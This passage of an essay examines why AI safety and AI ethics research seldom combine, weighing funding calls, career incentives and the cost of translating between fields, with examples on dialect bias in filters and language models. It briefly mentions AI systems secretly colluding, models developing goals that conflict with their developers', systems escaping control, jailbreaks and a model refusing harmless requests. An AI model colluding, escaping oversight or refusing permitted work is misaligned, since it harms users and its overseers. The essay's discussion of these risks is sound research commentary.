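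For NSF's safety programme, they would have had to turn the project into a testable claim, for example that changing the gender the model infers never moves an applicant's score by more than a fixed amount. Tracing the model's internals would have fitted well, since NSF wanted new ways to inspect them. The interviews could have helped explain why this property mattered, but findings about the applicants' lives would not have counted in the proposal's favour by themselves.

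Open Philanthropy might have funded the tracing, because applying interpretability to realistic tasks was one of its favoured topics. But none of its 21 areas concerned fairness, and it warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its own motivations. It was worried that AI systems of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and it wanted safety methods that would still work on systems far beyond human ability. Ben could probably have connected the tracing method to these concerns, but it is hard to see how he would have connected the interviews.

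The interviews would have been the stronger half of an application for the UK's systemic grants. Ben could have studied how employers rely on such software and what happens to the people it rejects, but correcting the model's representation of gender would have been out of scope.

On this reading, only the fairness programme would have paid for the project as Ben and the engineer designed it. The other three would have given them a reason to drop or shrink part of it. The effect on any one proposal is small, but it could add up, because researchers often plan projects with a funding call in mind. The example depends on judgements about how reviewers would apply the criteria, and another project might fit more of the calls. For instance, a study of whether safety filters fail speakers of some dialects would fit several of them without much change.

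Funders can also encourage researchers from many disciplines to work together without bringing the two fields any closer. The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, presents interdisciplinary collaboration as an aim of its Alignment Project. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported that the fund's first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects from over 800 applications. The projects covered mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but all of them served alignment. Likewise, the statisticians, lawyers and sociologists on an NSF fairness project would all have been working on fairness. A researcher who combined economics with machine learning under the Alignment Project would be doing interdisciplinary work but would not be a hybrid researcher.

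The coalition behind the project is similarly broad. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services among its members. Canada contributed up to $1 million for Canadian research through the research organisation CIFAR. With partners like these, the UK institute could have asked for work on alignment and fairness together. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* instead lists practical considerations for funding decisions, such as the sum requested, the project's length, the type of organisation and its computing needs.

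### A call that invited both fields

The UK's systemic safety grants are the best evidence against the funding explanation. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), which accompanied the call, describes systemic safety as drawing on both sociotechnical research and safety engineering, and expresses the hope of bringing these communities together. It suggests topics from both fields, including AI systems that secretly collude, the effect of situational awareness on how AI agents interact, emergency services that reinforce social biases, and legal software designed to improve fairness. It also combines the two fields' typical concerns in a question about how insurers could better price both continuing harm to particular communities and rare but enormous catastrophes.

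But the call was only for research on the systems around a model. On AI-generated misinformation, for example, applicants could study how to build trust in legitimate content but not how to train a model to be more accurate. This ruled out a large part of technical safety research, including most interpretability and alignment training. The institute was already working on models itself and wanted the grants to cover what it wasn't doing. As a result, the grant would pay for the sociotechnical half of a hybrid researcher's work but very little of the technical half.

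The awards were more mixed than this rule suggests. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, over 300 teams applied, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and the institute chose 20 on the advice of an expert panel. One Oxford team proposed to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate computers, which is recognisably technical safety work. Another Oxford project paired Nick Hawes, a robotics researcher, with the philosopher Ruth Chang to study how AI systems should handle hard choices. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, joined computer vision researchers on a project to assess and reduce the privacy risk from models that can work out where a photograph was taken.

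Several of these projects could produce papers that pass the paper test, but they are less likely to produce people who pass the person test, because each grant was worth at most £200,000 and the projects were to run for about a year. That is enough for a computer scientist and a philosopher to write something together, but probably not for either to build a second body of work. The institute called the grants exploratory and planned a second phase with larger ones. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the budget eventually rose from £4 million to £8.5 million.

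Even the full £8.5 million would be less than a third of what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. The average alignment grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum systemic safety grant. Other funders contributed to the Alignment Project, so the comparison is an imperfect measure of the UK government's priorities, but researchers deciding where to apply would still notice the difference.

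### How proposals across disciplines fare

Lists of winners can't show whether a funder turned down better hybrid proposals, because they leave out the rejected ones. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), Bromham, Dinnage and Hua analysed both funded and rejected proposals to another funder, the Australian Research Council. Their data covered all 18,476 proposals submitted to the council's Discovery Programme over five years. The programme covers fundamental research in every discipline, so proposals from all of them compete in one scheme.

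Applicants to the council choose codes for their project's fields and give each a percentage. The codes form a tree in which related fields share a branch. Bromham and colleagues scored each proposal's codes using a measure from ecology that describes how varied the species in a habitat are. A proposal scored higher if it was evenly divided between its fields and if those fields were far apart on the tree.

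A simpler index with the same two ingredients is

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the project in field $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between fields $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. Suppose two branches of computer science are 0.2 apart, while computer science and sociology are 1 apart. A project divided equally between the two branches of computer science scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One divided equally between computer science and sociology scores 0.5. If sociology makes up only a tenth of the project, the score falls to 0.18.

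Bromham and colleagues found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding, even after they accounted for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. Their data can't show why. Reviewers may have marked down work they only half understood, or proposals across distant fields may have been weaker on average because they are harder to write.

The finding supports the funding explanation less than it first appears to. A project that joined interpretability with technical fairness research would have scored low on this measure, since both belong to computer science, so its penalty would have been very small. The penalty would be much larger for projects like Ben's, which add interviews or legal analysis to technical work. The Australian results are therefore better evidence about mixing distant disciplines than about mixing safety and ethics.

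A later British study, *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (2021), by Sun, Livan, Ma and Latora, used 44,419 grants that the seven UK research councils had awarded between 2006 and 2018. It matched researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar researchers whose grants didn't. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers had less impact at first, but in the long run these researchers won more grants and more money. This doesn't contradict the earlier result for proposals, because an individual proposal can face worse odds even if the people who keep winning such grants do well. However, the study included only successful applications, so it leaves out anyone who tried an interdisciplinary career and never won a grant. The researchers it did include may have done well because they had already passed a hard selection process.

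Reviewers' unfamiliarity with one half of a proposal is a plausible cause of the Australian penalty, and it could affect AI funding too. Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list of areas was biased towards topics its evaluators knew, and that these weren't necessarily the most important ones. It expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to the listed areas. For its systemic grants, the UK's AI Safety Institute warned that it might choose partly at random which proposals went to the expert panel. Some randomness would help unusual proposals if reviewers were biased against them, but it would also let through some weaker ones.

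Bo and colleagues found that researchers report money as a barrier to studies with human participants, but this affects one method, not hybrid work in general.

### What governments changed in 2025

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

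In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that the research agreement for organisations working with the US AI Safety Institute had changed. The new version no longer mentioned "AI fairness" or "responsible AI" among the skills expected of them, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped the term "AI safety", so the change did not simply favour one field over the other. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

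NSF began terminating existing grants in April 2025, saying they no longer matched its priorities. It gave research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion as examples. Within weeks it had ended more than a thousand grants. In June a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers, but the order didn't cover researchers elsewhere.

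These decisions are documented, and people who lost grants were directly affected, but the effects on hybrid work are mostly inferred. AI ethics researchers probably lost more than safety researchers, because fairness research is closer to the topics NSF named. A hybrid researcher with both safety and fairness funding might then drop the fairness work, and a safety researcher might decide not to start any. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that avoiding the disputes between the fields can protect an institution's funding from political polarisation. But nobody has yet shown that researchers left hybrid work for this reason.

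Fairness researchers could instead describe their work as safety, security or robustness to keep it eligible for funding. Some might find real collaborators in those fields, while others would only change the words in their abstracts. Studies that sort papers by keyword would then find more mixed papers after 2025 even if nobody had changed what they were studying.

The UK's systemic grants are a small test of how much the change of policy affected funding, because the institute issued the call under its old name and announced the winners under its new one. It still funded sociotechnical research, including projects on workers' skills, accountability and "ethically informed" use of AI in the public sector. None of the 20 winning projects' titles mentions bias or fairness, although the call listed both as possible subjects. Without the titles of the 280 or so unsuccessful applications, we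 can't tell whether the institute turned such projects down or received few good ones.

The 2025 changes can't have caused the shortage. The studies of co-authorship and engagement use papers going back to 2020 and 2018, when the gap already existed. The new policies also didn't close NSF's two calls, which are now archived and had their final deadlines in August 2021 and January 2024. When the changes came, the one programme in the table that would have paid for Ben's whole project had been closed to new proposals for more than three years.

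### Whether neglect justifies separate funding

Funders accused of ignoring hybrid work can reasonably reply that their money does the most good where others aren't spending. Effective altruists call this the argument from neglectedness. It rests on diminishing returns, since the first few grants in a field fund the most promising projects and later grants fund slightly less promising ones.

If the total value of a field's research grows with the logarithm of the money $x$ spent on it, so that $V = a \ln x$, an extra pound adds

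$$\frac{dV}{dx} = \frac{a}{x},$$

where $a$ is the field's importance. Suppose two fields are equally important, and one receives £20 million a year and the other £200 million. An extra pound does ten times as much good in the smaller field. A funder who believes that alignment is the smaller field has good reason to spend everything there and leave fairness to others, even if it considers fairness just as important.

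UK AISI uses a version of this argument in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, explaining that it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". Its systemic grants followed similar reasoning, since they were meant to complement its own work on models and reach groups it had overlooked.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't clearly favour separate funding. Hybrid work is itself neglected, so a funder looking for neglected research should at least consider it. Hybrid work may be rare because it isn't very valuable, which in the formula would mean a small $a$ as well as a small $x$. But a funder would need evidence for this, and the argument from neglectedness provides none.

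Whether a topic seems neglected also depends on which research community is used for comparison. A topic that the safety community underrates may be well known in AI ethics, and a topic that both communities neglect may not look neglected to evaluators who know only one of them. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged favouring areas familiar to its evaluators, which conflicts with looking for neglected topics because the least familiar areas are often the neglected ones.

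A modest remedy would be for funders to reserve part of each budget for proposals that reviewers from both fields rank highly. This would also test the funding explanation. If many good proposals combining the two fields arrived, a lack of funding had probably been holding researchers back. If few arrived, or if reviewers from both fields found them weak, the other explanations would deserve more weight.

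Grants can't be the whole explanation, because AI companies pay many safety researchers' salaries. Transformer reports that these companies do a growing share of safety research. If the wording of grant calls were the main obstacle, company researchers should cross into fairness work more often than researchers at universities and non-profits. Roytburg and Miller's released data might allow a first comparison if someone added each author's employer. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out money as a cause, though, since companies have their own priorities. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff outside the research teams reviewed papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects researchers were willing to start.

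## The explanation from careers and training

According to the careers and training explanation, the people who award doctorates, review papers and hire researchers usually belong to one field and judge by its standards, so time spent in the other goes unrewarded. Some researchers say their supervisors discouraged them from working outside their field, and many newcomers to AI safety train in programmes that focus on safety topics. The evidence that reviewers and employers penalise people who cross fields is weaker, and nobody seems to have tracked the careers of researchers who combine the two.

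### How a career penalty would work

Ana, the hypothetical researcher who studies the internals of language models and interviews tenants rejected by screening software, could meet an obstacle at every step. Her doctoral supervisor works on interpretability and can't judge her interviews, so he urges her to write another interpretability paper. When she applies for an AI safety fellowship, the mentors want people who can help with their own projects, and her interviews add nothing to her application. When she submits papers, machine-learning reviewers expect the experiments of a full-time interpretability researcher, and FAccT reviewers expect the interviews of a trained social scientist. Finally, a committee hiring in interpretability compares her two interpretability papers with a specialist's four.

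Suppose each committee counts a paper in its own field as 1 and a paper in the other field as $w$, which lies between 0 and 1. Ana's four papers are then worth $2 + 2w$, or 2.5 if $w$ is 0.25, while the specialist's are worth 4. To match the specialist, Ana would need $n$ papers, divided equally between the fields, such that

$$\frac{n}{2}(1 + w) = 4,$$

which gives $n = 6.4$. A committee hiring in fairness would make the same calculation. Ana can therefore apply for twice as many jobs, but she isn't the strongest candidate for any of them.

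The penalty disappears if $w$ is 1, as it might be for a paper that answers a question in both fields and so counts fully with both committees. Some employers may also want one person who can teach or advise on both subjects. Career incentives could explain why few people work in both safety and ethics. But the same reasoning applies to any two fields, so it doesn't explain why these two would share fewer people than other neighbouring fields, if that is the case.

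### Supervisors and the barriers researchers report

The study closest to a survey of these pressures is one that Bo and colleagues released in August 2026. They asked researchers what keeps them from doing research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. They recruited unpaid respondents, mainly among people who had attended IASEAI's 2026 conference and had published at least one paper or held a senior position. They also advertised on social media and wrote to researchers who had written prominent papers.

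The survey was completed by 93 people, 17 of whom also gave interviews. By main research area, 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 in governance and 10 normative (philosophy and ethical theory). These areas only roughly match the two fields. Alignment counts as technical and empirical work on fairness as sociotechnical, but safety and ethics researchers could both choose governance. Most respondents (77 of 93) identified with more than one area.

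Respondents rated how severely each barrier had affected their ability to do research with people. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), the averages included:

| Barrier to research with human participants | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of access to participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to do such studies | 1.6 |
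| Concern about acceptance at the usual publication venues | 1.0 |
| Concern about career opportunities | 0.93 |

The last two rows count against the careers explanation. Concern about careers had the lowest average of all 12 barriers, and it was low in every area, from 0.71 for normative researchers to 1.0 for sociotechnical and governance researchers.

The survey may understate career pressure. It left out people who had already given up on research or had never entered it. An average can also hide a badly affected minority. If 23% of respondents had answered 4 and everyone else 0, the average would be 0.92. Some of the higher-rated barriers may also result from career pressure. For example, a doctoral student with three years left may lack time for interviews only because she needs several papers by the end. One interviewee had a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to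 go back to benchmarks, which can give a good result in a few months.

Still, if every shortage of time, money or advisers counts as a career barrier, no survey result could contradict the explanation. It seems fairer to accept that most of these respondents didn't see their careers as the main obstacle to studying people.

It is less clear how far this applies to hybrid work. A fairness researcher who interviews people may never work on AI safety, and combining interpretability with technical fairness research may not require human participants. The survey is therefore direct evidence about Ana's interviews but only indirect evidence about her decision to work in two fields.

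The interviews are better evidence that supervisors matter. One researcher's mentors opposed working with human participants, and two other researchers said their institutions and leaders didn't recognise the value of empirical methods. A doctoral student with sociotechnical interests had an adviser who cared only about improving benchmark scores and achieving human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Students in this position also had to find their own contacts, through student groups or by writing to strangers.

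Another student, a woman in a highly theoretical group, avoided research with people because she feared her colleagues would think "I am just here because I'm a woman". Men in the same group might not have this worry. Hers is a single account, but if the worry is common, some women who would like to do hybrid work have an extra reason to stay with theory.

These accounts show that supervisors and colleagues sometimes steer junior researchers away from a second set of methods, but not how often. The interviewees volunteered, and Bo and colleagues think these volunteers were probably more interested than most in research with people. The proposed remedies include joint supervision and funded rotations between research groups. A second supervisor who valued the interviews would help Ana finish her doctorate, but wouldn't change who sat on the committees she applied to afterwards.

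### How people enter each field

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas. They looked at four activities: building a community through web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI development, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. They argue that the community gains members and produces knowledge at the same time through these activities, and that each strengthens the other.

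They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about humanity's future and decides to make a career of working on AI risks. She then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. Her initial concern was broad enough that she might have gone into fairness research if a different group had recruited on her campus.

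Each activity could direct newcomers towards particular problems without anyone discouraging fairness research. Careers advisers tell people which problems they consider most important. A forecast that very powerful AI will arrive soon makes some of those problems look urgent, and prize organisers pay people to answer questions the organisers chose. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out of their analysis, so their study can't show whether AI safety influences its newcomers more than AI ethics influences its own.

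Fellowships are now a major route into technical safety work. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) matches early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. A small group of donors linked to effective altruism pays for much of this training, including MATS and the ARENA programme. With so many applicants for each place, someone who has worked on both safety and fairness has good reason to present herself as a safety specialist.

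Personal contacts matter too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. People need the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. A good fairness researcher is more likely than a good safety researcher to be a stranger to the people choosing, so informal selection would favour those already in the community even if nobody objected to fairness research.

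Fellowships, however, could make hybrid careers easier. A fairness researcher who wins a place gets a mentor, a project and an introduction to the safety community in far less time than a second doctorate would take. Bo and colleagues think the existing safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's narrow range of methods. They suggest adding places for people who want to do research with human participants.

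Routes into AI ethics seem to have been studied much less. FAccT and AIES have run programmes for doctoral students, and many of the field's researchers probably enter through ordinary doctorates in computer science, law, philosophy or the social sciences. If so, an ethics researcher with a doctorate could apply for a safety fellowship, but a safety researcher who had trained only through fellowships would struggle to get a university post in ethics. Moving from ethics to safety may therefore be easier, and we would then expect more people to do it than to move the other way. We might be able to test this with Roytburg and Miller's data by checking which field each mixed author published in first.

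### What crossing fields does to a publication record

The best numbers on publishing across fields come from outside AI. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of an article published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) studied 854 scientists from 52 university research centres that worked with industry, and about 32,000 of the scientists' articles. They scored each article with the index $D$ given earlier for grant proposals, but calculated it from the fields of the works the article cited. An article scored higher if it drew evenly on fields that had little in common.

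In Leahey and colleagues' model, a scientist at the 80th percentile for this score published 24 articles, compared with 26 for a scientist at the 20th percentile. Among scientists with the same number of articles, those at the 80th percentile received 297 citations and those at the 20th received 253. After Leahey and colleagues accounted for interdisciplinary scientists publishing less, the overall effect on citations was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that did very well and more that hardly anyone cited, which makes such work risky for someone who will soon need a job.

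A loss of two articles is small, and citing many fields reduced output only when the fields were unlike each other. As with the Australian grant proposals, this suggests that combining interpretability with technical fairness research would probably carry little or no penalty. The penalty also almost vanished in fields where interdisciplinary work was common, so it might shrink for hybrid work as more people did it, although it could deter too many people for that to happen.

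The more important result for hybrid researchers is that scientists who wrote separate papers in different fields, as Ana does, published more than their colleagues. Lower output was associated only with combining distant fields within a single paper, as Ben and the safety engineer did. On this evidence, someone could pass the person test without publishing less.

But this result may be partly circular, because a scientist with more papers has had more chances to cite different fields. Leahey and colleagues also mention a national survey in which academics who worked outside the field of their doctorate reported fewer publications. From this evidence, we can't tell whether having two separate bodies of work makes people less productive.

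The same research suggests that reviewers are not the main problem. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, concludes that most of the loss in productivity arises while people plan and carry out the work, because they have to learn new concepts and techniques and make themselves understood to collaborators. This fits the translation explanation better than the careers one.

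The evidence on reviewers is limited, though. Among 711 articles published in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones spent no longer under review, but this comparison leaves out rejected papers. Among working papers posted online, those that journals later published were somewhat more interdisciplinary than the rest (p = 0.054). The draft gives a total of 220 working papers but compares 122 published ones with 115 unpublished ones, a total of 237. In the published article's abstract, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko still say that "hurdles in the review process" may contribute to the lower output.

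Leahey's *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* describes interviews with 18 scholars on a fellowship that pays for training in a second field. They reported difficulties both in producing interdisciplinary work and in having others evaluate it, even though they already had tenure. Someone on a temporary contract would have more to lose. Consistent with this, the 2015 draft found that scientists at middle-ranking universities did less interdisciplinary work than those at the top or bottom. Leahey and colleagues suggest that people in the middle conform because their standing is less secure.

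AI safety and AI ethics also reward different kinds of publication. Some safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, that they already worked with everybody they wanted to reach or didn't know how to write machine-learning papers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks that even a fast conference, which takes three months, is too slow. A university committee might give a researcher little credit for a safety record built on blog posts, while a safety organisation might see a slow interview study as lost time. But most peer-reviewed papers in both fields appear at the same general conferences, so a technical researcher could publish in both without changing venue.

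### Why a committee might pass over a mixed record

A sociological theory suggests one reason employers might undervalue hybrid researchers without disliking their work. In *The categorical imperative*, Zuckerman (1999) argued that products do worse when the critics who specialise in their category don't review them, because buyers can't tell what the products are. He tested this on the American stock market from 1985 to 1994, treating firms as the products and securities analysts as the critics. Firms had lower share prices if the analysts who specialised in their industries didn't cover them.

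Something similar could happen to Ana. An interpretability specialist on the hiring committee might feel unable to judge the interviews she conducted for her research, and a fairness specialist might feel unable to judge her analysis of models. Each would leave the evaluation to the other, and the committee would choose a candidate whom at least one member could confidently recommend.

However, the stock-market evidence for this theory has not held up. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the three sets of results they tested. They traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original study and to differences between analyst datasets. The results also changed under other plausible assumptions and in a later period.

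Leahey and colleagues cite other support for the theory, including studies which found that film actors who took on too many different kinds of role had trouble getting work, and that eBay sellers who listed goods in several categories did worse at auction. They also cite research suggesting that audiences looking for something they can easily classify dislike mixed offerings, while those looking for something new may prefer them. A department filling a post in interpretability is probably the first kind of audience, and a new institute for safe and ethical AI might be the second.

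None of this research covers hiring in AI safety or ethics. Researchers could study it fairly easily by sending hiring committees invented applications to rank. Each application would list the same number of papers, of similar quality, but some would have all their papers in one field and others would divide them between the two. If the committees ranked the mixed applicants as highly as the specialists, $w$ would be close to 1 and this part of the careers explanation would fail.

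### Jobs at AI companies

For many researchers, the most attractive jobs are in companies. Transformer puts the average doctoral stipend in computer science at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers believe they need a company job to work on the most advanced models. If a company has separate teams for safety and ethics, a new researcher joins one and answers to its managers. In 2020, for example, Google's Ethical AI team was part of Google Research, while DeepMind, owned by the same parent company, employed its own safety researchers. Someone in either group could take an interest in the other's problems but had less reason to publish on them.

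Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team until both left in a dispute that began with a research paper. In late 2020, Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and the company ended her employment in December. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru said she had been fired. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

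The dispute made company jobs look riskier for ethics researchers, but safety researchers have faced publication review too. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's review process to Transformer said most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher said the company applied a much lower standard to claims about how good AI would be than to claims about its downsides. Papers in both fields are often about downsides, so this kind of review gives researchers a reason to avoid unwelcome findings but not much reason to choose one field over the other.

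Separate teams are probably the bigger obstacle. The shared teams that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend would at least put researchers under managers responsible for both kinds of work. If a company set one up, comparing the papers its researchers wrote before and after would show whether sharing a manager was enough to bring the two kinds of research together.

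## The explanation from the cost of translation

Even if a funder paid Ana's salary for ten years and a university promised her a permanent job however she divided her time, she would still need years to learn two sets of skills. For her interviews with tenants, she needs to know whom to recruit, how to ask questions without suggesting answers, and when she has heard enough to draw a conclusion. For her work on language models, she needs to run experiments on a model's internals and check that an apparent pattern wasn't produced by the method itself.

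A researcher who combined the two fields would also have to define terms and defend methods that a specialist could take for granted, because every paper that used both would have readers who knew only one. Leahey found that most of the productivity lost in interdisciplinary research is lost in planning and doing the work, which is what we would expect if this extra work were substantial.

Like the careers explanation, the translation explanation could apply to any two fields, so it needs some reason why safety and ethics are unusually hard to combine. One possible reason is that they share so many words. Newcomers usually assume they know what a familiar word means, so they don't look it up as they would an unfamiliar one.

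### Five words with two meanings

The table lists five words and gives a typical use of each in both fields. Many researchers know both uses, and some papers in each field use the words as the other field typically does.

| Word | Typical use in AI safety | Typical use in AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Getting a system to pursue the intended goal | The choice of whose values a system follows, or the training methods companies use to make models behave |
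| Bias | Often a systematic error in an estimate | An unjust disadvantage for a group of people |
| Robustness | Working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | Often, staying fair when the population or the data change |
| Harm | Damage a system could do if it failed, escaped control or served a malicious user | Damage to particular people, including lost opportunities and demeaning treatment |
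| Interpretability | Understanding a model's internals well enough to monitor or control it | Explaining a decision so that the person affected can understand or challenge it |

The word "alignment" can be ambiguous even in a short sentence. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) defines it as the extent to which language models behave according to human preferences and values, then warns that alignment strategies may make dialect bias worse. This warning is a testable claim if alignment means a set of training methods, but if it means success at giving people what they value, it is odd to say that more of it would harm some of them. Readers have to work out which meaning applies before they can decide whether they disagree.

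"Bias" is just as ambiguous, because it can mean systematic error or unjust treatment. Suppose the people who labelled a filter's training data marked harmless dialect messages as abusive. A filter that reproduced those labels perfectly would show no systematic error when tested against them, but it would still treat dialect speakers unjustly.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the different meanings of "harm" to the danger each field grew up around, which was extinction for AI safety and inequality for fair machine learning. The two fields then developed different mathematics. Safety researchers borrowed from game theory to study how a system could learn what a person wants. Fairness researchers wrote criteria for equal treatment, some of which are incompatible with each other.

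### What two researchers would report about one filter

In a hypothetical example, a messaging service uses a filter to block harmful messages. Its staff test the filter on a set of harmful messages and on 10,000 harmless ones, 9,000 in standard English and 1,000 in a minority dialect. They then tighten the filter and test it again.

| | Original filter | Tightened filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages missed | 10% | 3% |
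| Harmless standard English messages blocked | 180 (2%) | 360 (4%) |
| Harmless dialect messages blocked | 120 (12%) | 240 (24%) |
| All harmless messages blocked | 300 (3%) | 600 (6%) |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 20 points |
| Ratio between the groups | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

A safety researcher would probably report that tightening the filter cut missed harm by 70% and raised wrongful blocks from 3% to 6%. A fairness researcher would probably report that the gap between the groups doubled, and that the filter now blocks almost a quarter of dialect speakers' harmless writing. Both reports are accurate, but someone who read only one would have little idea what the other contained.

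Fairness researchers could also disagree among themselves. One might point out that the ratio is still six to one, and that dialect speakers suffer 40% of the wrongful blocks under either setting. Another might point out that dialect messages used to get through 90% as often as standard English ones (88% against 98%) and now get through only 79% as often (76% against 96%). So the fairness gap has stayed the same, grown slightly or grown more, depending on the measure.

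A hybrid researcher has to choose among these measures and then decide whether the tighter filter is worth having. To decide, she needs to know how common harmful messages are, which neither report includes. If $H$ harmful messages arrive for every 10,000 harmless ones, tightening the filter stops another $0.07H$ of them and wrongly blocks another 300 harmless ones. That is nearly nine wrongful blocks for each extra harmful message stopped if $H = 500$, but less than one if $H = 5{,}000$. She also has to judge how bad the harmful messages are, since they could be anything from mild insults to death threats.

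She should also ask who receives the harmful messages the filter misses. Suppose one in ten harmful messages is aimed at dialect speakers. The filter could miss 12% of those and 2% of the rest, and the average would still be 3%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of language models' safety behaviour, warns that evaluations without a breakdown by demographic group will overlook the least protected communities.

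She might prefer to avoid the choice by improving the filter. She could set a more lenient threshold for dialect messages, but then the service would have to guess which dialect each person was writing in, and it could let through more abuse written in that dialect. She could collect better examples of the dialect, but she would need speakers to label them. Either way, she would need some of the skills of both fields.

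### The same problem in real language models

Researchers have known about this problem for years. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways to make the text written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less offensive. One trained the model further on inoffensive text, two steered its choice of words as it wrote, and one generated ten versions and kept the least offensive.

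They measured the damage to the model's other abilities with perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ words or word parts:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words. One steering method made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in what Xu and colleagues call White-Aligned English, and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and the other steering method, at the strongest setting shown, raised that ratio to almost 400.

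The invented filter kept its six-to-one ratio when the staff tightened it, but GPT-2's ratio grew enormously. The figure of 400 shows the direction of the effect more reliably than it shows what users would have experienced, because strong settings damaged the model's English generally. Xu and colleagues used a much milder setting in their main comparison because the default made perplexity almost infinite. But the crowdworkers who compared the models' writing also found that quality fell more after prompts in African-American English, especially in staying on topic.

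Xu and colleagues blamed the training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English had misjudged it as toxic, and abuse directed at minority groups often contained the words for those groups. The methods therefore learned to avoid the dialect and those words along with the abuse.

Their paper is encouraging for anyone who hopes to work in both fields. They described a single result as both a loss of equity and brittleness under distribution shift, so readers from either field could see why it mattered. But the translation took fairly little work in this case because they used language-processing methods throughout and did not have to interview the speakers whose dialect the model could no longer process correctly.

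The problem has persisted with the newer methods developers now use to shape language models. Many use reward models, which score possible answers during training by how much people are expected to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was on average 4% lower for text in African American Language than for text in White Mainstream English.

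One result seems to go the other way. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models the openings of Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics and asked for one-sentence responses. Google's Gemma-3-12B almost never refused when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. When a prompt in standard English described the user as Black, the odds of refusal rose by 400%. The other model hardly refused anything, so the finding about refusals comes from Gemma alone. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model and did not recruit native speakers.

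Haq and Saldías call the low refusal rate a "dialect jailbreak". In AI safety, a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Completing a sentence from Wikipedia is usually harmless, so a model that refused less may have been right more often. They acknowledge that they did not test malicious requests. A safety researcher who read only the abstract could easily get a more alarming impression of the result.

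Translation can also reveal that two problems are the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that researchers usually study wrongful blocking as a fairness problem and missed harm as a problem of robustness or coverage. It argues that both happen because systems judge messages by their wording rather than by what the sender is doing. The same words, "Don't tell your mum about our chats", might come from an adult grooming a child or from an older sister planning a surprise.

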